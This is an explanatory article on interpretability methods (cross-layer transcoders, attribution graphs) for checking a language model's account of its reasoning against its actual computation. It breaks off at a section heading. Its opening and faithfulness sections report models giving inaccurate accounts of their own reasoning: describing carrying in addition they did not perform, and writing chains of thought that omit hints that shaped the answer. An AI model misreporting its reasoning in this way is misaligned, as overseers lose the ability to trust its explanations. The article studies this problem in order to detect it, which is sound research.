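# Using an interpretable replacement model to check what a language model computes against what it says

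## What a model says about its reasoning and what it computes

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic, how it added 36 and 59, it can reply that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model used a different method. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

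Checking a model's account of its reasoning against what it computes is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. Researchers replace parts of the network with components that people can interpret, trace a single answer back through those components, and then test the trace on the original network.

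The check matters because people already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of how the model works. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use such reasoning and estimated that 244 of them present it as a way of interpreting the model. The estimates were 16 of 42 for the papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for those on autonomous systems.

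### Two kinds of account

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Models produce text piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the ones after it, so a chain of thought can be part of the computation. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 may write that the hypotenuse is 13, then use the written 13 as input when it adds up the sides.

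An after-the-fact explanation is one a model writes for an answer it has already given. For example, the model wrote its reply about carrying the 1 after it had answered 95. The reply therefore cannot have helped produce that answer, and can only be an accurate or inaccurate report of how the model reached it.

A chain of thought written before the answer can affect the answer but doesn't necessarily do so. Barez and colleagues describe a chain in which the model wrongly gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without noting the change. The written steps lead to a perimeter of 33, but the model answered 30, so it did some of the computation outside those steps. Researchers have also put hints in prompts and obtained chains of thought that support the hinted answer but omit the hint.

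Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model can describe a method it did not use because it learns to explain and to calculate by different processes. People who explain addition in the training text describe carrying, so a model that has learned to imitate their explanations will describe carrying too. When the model learns to add, training adjusts its weights towards whatever computation produces the right digits, and that computation need not resemble any method a person has written down. Ordinary next-word training does not compare the model's explanation with its computation.

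Self-reports can still be informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns whose content Claude can report. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" is active even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. But the set holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under a tenth of what goes on inside the model, and Claude is worse at reporting the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds the wider evidence mixed. Models sometimes detect concepts that researchers have injected into their activations, yet in one experiment they predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting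 for how random their output is) no better than that of other models. A given self-report may well be accurate, but confirming that takes evidence from outside the report.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's spider experiment, likens it to a shared memory. At the start it encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the stream and adds something to it:

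$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's attention output has been added but before its MLP output has. Each part adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' outputs. We can therefore ask how much a particular part contributed to an answer.

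Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine which earlier positions that position takes information from. In "36+59=", attention brings information about the two numbers to the equals sign, where the model has to produce the sum.

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works within one position. It expands the stream into a much longer list of numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and compresses the result back to the original size:

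$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A common choice for $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron's output may stay at zero after a small increase in its input but become positive after a slightly larger one. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token.

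### Why researchers look for features

Researchers moved away from reading MLPs neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Since each concept can't have its own neuron, the network represents each one as a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for large $d$ it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are active at once, they interfere with one another only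 slightly.

Under that hypothesis, researchers need units that match concepts better than neurons do. They get them by training a second network to supply features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often stand for something a person can name. They guess a feature's name from the texts on which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues report that they first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9". They could check that guess against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most concepts don't have a complete set of cases to check against.

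Superposition now looks less secure as an explanation than it did. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the classic image model. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which look like unrelated inputs, but it adds the same word, "John", for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

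Individual neurons may be more readable than the field believed, but a large model still has a great many of them to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons under test in each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error for 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

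### Why a transcoder suits tracing

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can both supply features. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations at one point, such as the output of an MLP, from a few active features. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, also using a few active features, so it imitates a step of computation rather than re-describing a state.

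This difference matters for tracing how one concept contributes to another. Suppose a researcher puts an autoencoder on each side of an MLP. The autoencoders give a list of concepts going in and a list coming out, but the original MLP, with its thousands of neurons, still sits between them. How much an incoming concept contributes to an outgoing one depends on the state of all those neurons at that moment. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes the nonlinearity as cutting the connection. The researcher is left with a linear approximation that holds only for small changes.

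A transcoder takes the MLP's place. For MLP input $x$, feature $i$ has an activation $a_i$, and the active features together produce the predicted output $\hat{y}$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines what the feature responds to, the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature writes when active, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If we hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling between layers fixed, an earlier feature contributes to a later feature's input in proportion to the earlier feature's activation. For example, with invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has strength 0.5, it contributes 2. The only remaining nonlinearity is inside each feature, where it determines whether that feature switches on.

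The evidence is mixed on whether transcoders are less accurate than autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders did at equal sparsity. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two on an image generator, holding architecture and training setup constant, and found that transcoders matched or slightly outperformed autoencoders in all six configurations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides the cleanest test because it uses a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its vectors matched the true ones 52.6 percent better. This result is encouraging, but an ordinary MLP's output may not break down into a few clean vectors.

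It is also unclear whether transcoder features are better units than plain neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied a task in which a model must name a later year than the one given. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly in neurons and found them as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are effectively neurons. It seems safest to treat features as a convenient choice of unit that may or may not match the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues got better results from transcoders, but they note that the method's later steps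 also work on neurons, so the method does not depend on features.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" to describe both a model's explanations and their own replacement models, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought or other explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues, in their paper on chains of thought, require the written steps to be sound, to affect the answer (so that negating a step would change it), and to disclose all the relevant causes. Soundness is not needed for checking explanations against computations, because if a model adds by a bad rule and its explanation gives that rule, the two match. Disclosure also need not be exhaustive, since no readable text could list every operation in the network.

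Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the replacement model computes its outputs in the same way as the original, rather than just producing the same outputs. For example, suppose two programs multiply whole numbers up to 12, one by looking up a stored table and the other by repeated addition. They give the same answers for every product in the table, but differ on 13 times 13, which the table lacks, or when someone alters the running total that only the second program keeps. Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both models and comparing the effects. They warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the MLP it replaced. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) relays a similar caution from Chris Olah, one of Ameisen's co-authors, that an interpretable replacement model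 may get its predictions right through shortcuts or memorised patterns.

The central difficulty is that the replacement model is itself an account of the original, and it may be wrong too. If a model writes that it carried the 1 and the trace contains no carrying, the explanation may be unfaithful. The transcoder may also have learned a way of adding that the original does not use, or missed a carrying step that the original does use. A researcher cannot tell which of these happened by comparing the text with the trace. Agreement between the two does not prove that the explanation is faithful either, because a researcher who has read the explanation may be influenced by it when naming the features.

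Lindsey and colleagues treat their traces as hypotheses, which they test by changing a feature's activation in the original model and measuring the effect. They settle on their feature labels and groupings before looking at the results. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train transcoders on the model's MLPs, or take published ones, and put them in the MLPs' place to form a replacement model.
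2. Fit the replacement to one prompt by keeping the original's attention patterns and adding back whatever the transcoders got wrong.
3. Trace the answer back through the features as an attribution graph, a map of which tokens and features fed which others, then prune it and label what remains.
4. Change the important features in the original model and see whether its output responds as the graph predicts.
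5. Compare the mechanism that survives with the model's chain of thought or after-the-fact explanation.

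## Building or choosing the replacement model

The simplest replacement model uses per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each of which replaces the MLP of a single layer. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used such transcoders to trace circuits on single prompts and to study prompt-independent links between features.

In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of that tracing method but changed the transcoder. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. They also added error nodes to the trace to represent the transcoder's errors, and a pruning method that accounts for each feature's influence through the whole graph.

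### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A CLT has a set of features for each layer of the original model. At a given token position, it takes the residual stream $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and computes the activations of that layer's features:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

Here $a^\ell$ is the list of activations. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$ is one feature's encoder vector, so the multiplication gives every feature a score for how well the stream matches what it responds to. JumpReLU then sets the low scores to zero:

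$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold learned in training. JumpReLU removes weak matches without shrinking strong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 becomes 0 and a score of 0.6 stays at 0.6. An ordinary ReLU would have kept the 0.4.

The CLT then predicts the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ from the active features of that layer and all the layers before it:

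$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the decoder vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. A feature has one activation at each token position but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In a three-layer model, a feature in layer 1 has three decoder vectors, a feature in layer 2 has two, and a feature in layer 3 has one. The prediction for the third MLP is the sum of what the active features in all three layers write to it.

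To train the CLT, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, record what goes into and comes out of each MLP, and adjust the CLT until its predictions are close to the recorded outputs. The original model does not change. Training minimises the sum of two losses, the first of which is the reconstruction error:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$$

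This is the squared distance between the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, summed over all $L$ layers. Because the sum includes every layer, the CLT has to match the model's intermediate results as well as its final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this keeps the CLT's computation close to the original model's, though it doesn't guarantee that.

With only this loss, the CLT could use thousands of features for every token, and nobody could read the result. The second loss makes active features costly:

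$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Multiplying the norm of that vector by the activation $a_i^\ell$ gives the size of the feature's total output. If the penalty used only the activation, training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors, without changing the features' outputs.

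The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off just below 1. For example, tanh(2) is about 0.96 and tanh(4) is about 0.999, so doubling the output of a strongly active feature barely increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features. By contrast, a penalty proportional to activation, which early sparse autoencoders used, also shrinks the activations of the features that training keeps.

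The researchers chose the constants $c$, which controls how quickly the penalty levels off, and $\lambda$, which controls how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. The number of features in a trace therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice to keep the graphs interpretable, and we shouldn't take it as a measurement of how many concepts the model is using.

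The training text also matters, because a CLT trained on few conversations may reconstruct them poorly. That is a problem for anyone who wants to check what a model says in conversation. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model had only been trained to predict text, so they used ordinary pretraining text, about 3 billion tokens for the largest CLT. Haiku had been trained further as an assistant, so they mixed in data from that stage and used about 16 billion tokens in the largest run.

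Once the CLT is trained, the researchers run the model with the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Small errors then build up across layers. The residual stream at layer 10, for example, already contains the errors from layers 1 to 9, so the CLT receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which came from the original model.

### Cross-layer or per-layer

The main argument for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) over per-layer transcoders (PLTs) is that they give shorter paths. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to understand because they have fewer links to interpret.

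Much of the saving comes from removing repeated features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early becomes a smaller part of the total unless later layers write it again. With PLTs, each of those later layers has its own feature for the same concept. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark", the PLT trace contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced them all to features in layer 1.

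A long chain can also break if the PLT at one layer has no Copenhagen feature, because that step becomes an error node and the researcher can't follow the path back any further. A CLT gives a shorter path, but the original model may do the work in several steps, in which case the shorter path misdescribes its mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs beat PLTs on feature interpretability (as scored by language models), reconstruction error, and agreement with the original model's output. Both beat plain neurons by a wide margin. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other change they tried. In one example, the share of influence that reached the answer without passing through an error node was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs.

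The price is size. A CLT has as many encoder vectors as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, but it has about $L/2$ times as many decoder vectors. For the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, that comes to nine times as many. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
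|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, the first would take a little over a day and the second about 20 days. The larger model would take 18 times as long. Its 2.5 times as many features and three times as many training tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from longer vectors and more layers to write to.

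These estimates assume a single run that goes well. In an actual run, reported in *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Their compression format reduced that to about 4 terabytes but introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent.

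PLTs take less compute per feature, but not necessarily less overall, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same quality. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute, the CLT was better on some measures and about equal on others. They still expect PLTs to give interesting results for groups that find them easier to build. I wouldn't rule out PLTs based on their numbers, because the CLT's advantage is clear in path length but modest per unit of compute.

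### The return to neurons

Neurons need no training, and they are parts of the original model, so there is no second network that might have learned to do the job differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by setting every neuron below some activation level to zero and treating the rest as the units of the graph. Neurons performed worst, but they look considerably better in several later studies.

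Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

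The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks many neurons that look incoherent began by detecting something simple and expanded from there. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

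Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, address two further reasons researchers had for giving up on neurons. The first was that models seem to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a trace of a remembered fact through neurons may be long and still be readable.

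A readable neuron should also have a description that predicts what it does. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, using only the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 percent as much of the damage from removing it as the best possible simulation could have.

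Some evidence suggests that neurons are also useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

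Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a transcoder trained on the earlier version may no longer fit the fine-tuned one. A researcher who works with neurons instead can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron before fine-tuning.

The remaining disadvantage of neurons is their number. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model used an average of 88 features per token across all its layers. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer, though they used a different model and their neurons met a much stricter standard of accuracy than the CLT did. Even so, a graph with hundreds of nodes per layer at every token is hard to read, and larger models need even more, according to inneratom-ai's count.

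Pruning may solve part of this problem, because many active neurons will have little to do with the answer. Arora and colleagues trace circuits in neurons by estimating each neuron's contribution from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would change another. Neurons now seem a reasonable place to start if a model has no published transcoder or was recently fine-tuned, though a good CLT still gives a shorter trace where one exists.

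### How to judge a replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues report three basic measurements. Reconstruction error is the difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, relative to the size of the true outputs and averaged across layers. The number of active features per token indicates how much a person has to read. Next-token agreement is how often the replacement model and the original assign the highest probability to the same token.

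| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Next-token agreement | 50% | not reported |

The first two measurements only make sense together, because a CLT can always lower its error by using more features. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features as the other CLT and uses more than twice as many per token, yet its error is almost twice as large, so Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidently harder to imitate. Larger CLTs did better on both models, but their features were more specific. A researcher looking for one general feature may find dozens of narrow ones and have to group them by hand.

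Agreement is only 50 percent, even though the error is just 11.5 percent. This is partly because errors build up from layer to layer and partly because of how the prompts were chosen. To filter out "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only cases in which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence.

The filter makes a large difference because much ordinary text is easy to predict. After "in spite", almost any working language model will rank "of" first, and so will a fairly crude replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of tokens are easy, and that the replacement matches the original on 99 percent of those and on half of the other 30 percent. The same replacement would score 84 percent on the whole text and 50 percent on the hard tokens.

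This makes it hard to compare the 50 percent with the 98.7 percent that a 2026 study of memory in AI agents reports for a small model. A small model is easier to imitate, and a replacement tested on prompts with only a few plausible answers can make sizeable errors without changing which answer comes first. Unless both replacements are tested on equally difficult prompts, we can't tell from the gap of almost 49 points which is better. The comparison also depends on whether the researchers added the errors back before they measured. With errors added back and attention patterns frozen, the replacement's output equals the original's by construction, so agreement is 100 percent however good or bad the transcoder is.

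The most useful test set for checking a model's account of its reasoning consists of examples of the behaviour in question. A researcher who wants to know how a model adds should measure how often the replacement agrees with the original model on sums. A replacement could score well on general web text yet disagree with the original on most sums, or score poorly only because of passages unrelated to arithmetic.

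### What is available in 2026

Anthropic has not released the code it uses to train CLTs, but open tools cover each part of the work, so few people need to build everything themselves. The circuit-tracer library computes attribution graphs, prunes them and runs interventions. On Neuronpedia, people can browse features and graphs. Both tools work with pretrained transcoders.

CLT-Forge, a library from Draye and colleagues, adds the training stage. It spreads the features over several chips, since a large CLT doesn't fit on one, and collects the texts that activate each feature most so that a language model can describe the feature. It then passes the CLT to circuit-tracer, which builds the graphs. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, its CLTs explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Both scores range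 from 0 to 1 and are higher when less of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. Draye and colleagues also tried training on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so reconstruction error is still used as a proxy for it.

The newest published CLT is for a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and released the weights in November. They wanted to avoid the repeated training runs that JumpReLU requires. Researchers using JumpReLU can't tell in advance how many active features a given sparsity penalty will produce, so they have to train repeatedly to find out, and each run takes a lot of compute for a large CLT.

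The alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the others to zero. Keeping the same number in each layer of a CLT gives uneven results because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features per layer, about 5 to 12 percent of the variance was unexplained in the first few layers and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK instead ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. Each feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors, so features that add more to the reconstruction rank higher. After training, most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer had fewer than one on average.

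All four methods compared below are CLTs with the same number of features. "Per-Layer TopK" limits each layer to a fixed number of active features, which can still write to later layers.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
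| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

BatchTopK picks the strongest features across a whole batch of training tokens. A single prompt has no such batch, so the method has to use thresholds estimated from the training data. These thresholds were too high and left fewer features active than intended.

Sharing the allowance between layers lowered unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point. It improved 27 layers and made the last nine worse. Cross-Layer TopK's larger lead over JumpReLU is harder to interpret because 41.2 percent of the features in the JumpReLU CLT had stopped activating, against about 3 percent in the TopK versions. Zhuo and colleagues also trained the JumpReLU CLT with a different sparsity penalty from the tanh penalty Ameisen and colleagues used. The result therefore doesn't show that Cross-Layer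 TopK would beat Anthropic's recipe.

The JumpReLU row also shows that reconstruction error alone is not a reliable way to choose a CLT. JumpReLU has the worst error in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes through the graph.

The gain in speed is more certain. Because the number of active features is fixed, the software can skip the inactive ones without counting them, and each training step ran 2.9 times faster than in the standard set-up. Making CLTs larger should also continue to improve them. In these experiments, doubling the number of features cut unexplained variance by about 11 percent, and doubling the number active per token cut it by about 9 percent.

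The CLT-Forge models' higher replacement scores, about 0.8 against 0.617 for this one, don't show that they are better, because they imitate much smaller models and Zhuo and colleagues chose their 100 prompts to be difficult. For each prompt, the original model had to predict the right token without giving it too high a probability, and the token had to be rare and not already in the prompt.

Qwen3-8B-Base is also a base model, so it has not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The text used to train the CLT included written reasoning and instructions, but the activations came from the base model. Anyone checking the assistant version's explanations would first need to measure how well the CLT fits that version, and might have to train a new CLT.

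Progress on CLTs may now depend more on groups outside Anthropic. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components to understand them fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Cross-Layer TopK came from ByteDance and two universities, and CLT-Forge from a group based mainly in Tübingen and Toronto.

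## Tracing one answer: the attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one token of one answer. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node directly contributed to another. The replacement model as trained often gives a different answer from the original model, so researchers have to fit it to the prompt before they can draw the graph.

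### Fitting the replacement model to one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. A normalisation denominator is the number the model divides the residual stream by, to control its size, before passing it to a layer.

They then build a local replacement model, in which the transcoder still replaces the MLPs but the attention patterns and denominators stay fixed at their recorded values. At every layer and token position, they also add back the transcoder's error, which is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

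Fixing the attention patterns makes the effects between features linear. In the original model, a change in the stream can alter both the information that attention moves and the positions it takes that information from. With the pattern fixed, attention only multiplies by constants, so doubling the information at an earlier token doubles the amount that arrives from it. Fixing the denominators has the same purpose. The input to any feature is then a plain sum:

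$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the score of feature $t$ before JumpReLU, and $A_{s \to t}$ is the contribution from source $s$, which can be a token, an earlier feature or an error. Suppose a feature receives 3 from a token, 1.5 from an earlier feature and −0.5 from an error. Its score is 4, and if its threshold is below 4, its activation is also 4.

On this prompt, the local replacement model's residual stream, MLP outputs and logits exactly equal the original model's, however bad the transcoder is. If none of the transcoder's features were active, the errors would equal the full MLP outputs. We therefore can't infer from the match whether the two models use the same mechanism.

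Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a function near one point but can differ from it further away. For example, $x^2$ and $6x - 9$ are both 9 when $x$ is 3, but they are 25 and 21 when $x$ is 5. A Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at the chosen point, but the local replacement model has no such guarantee, so it may respond differently from the original model to even a small change in its activations.

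Each prompt needs its own local replacement model and graph. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, call attribution graphs "execution traces" in a joint review. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many related prompts.

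### Nodes and edges

Ameisen and colleagues use four types of node:

- Output nodes are candidates for the next token. The graph includes the most probable tokens until they cover 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Fewer than three are usually enough.
- Feature nodes are active features. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes.
- Token nodes are the starting vectors of the tokens in the prompt.
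- Error nodes are the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce, one for each layer and token position. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

The edge from one feature to another is the source's activation multiplied by an effective weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The activation $a_s$ depends on how strongly the source feature responds to this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's score would rise for each unit of that activation:

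$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{T} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ covers every route between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. It leaves out routes through MLPs, because the graph represents those with other features and error nodes. The sum runs over all the layers that a cross-layer feature writes to before the target reads the stream.

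Ameisen and colleagues work backwards from one target at a time, because even a short prompt can have millions of edges and calculating each weight separately would be slow. They start with the target's encoder vector at the target's layer and position and pass it back through the network, like a gradient during training. They block the routes through MLPs and treat the attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants.

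At every earlier layer and position, this backward pass gives a vector that shows which changes in the stream would raise the target's score. The dot product of that vector with a source's decoder vector gives the weight for that layer. Adding these weights across layers and multiplying by the source's activation gives the edge. A single backward pass finds all the edges into one target, so the whole graph needs about one pass for every active feature. Starting at the output and tracing back only from the nodes that seem to matter most can save time on long prompts.

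For example, the 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" with 99.2 percent probability. The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place, and these lead to features for writing "DAG".

One feature on the path to the answer promotes acronyms containing "DA". Its largest inputs are 0.098 from a feature for "digital", 0.083 from a feature for "analyses" and 0.071 from an error node. A feature for writing a short acronym contributes −0.020, which reduces its activation. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

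### Adding up influence

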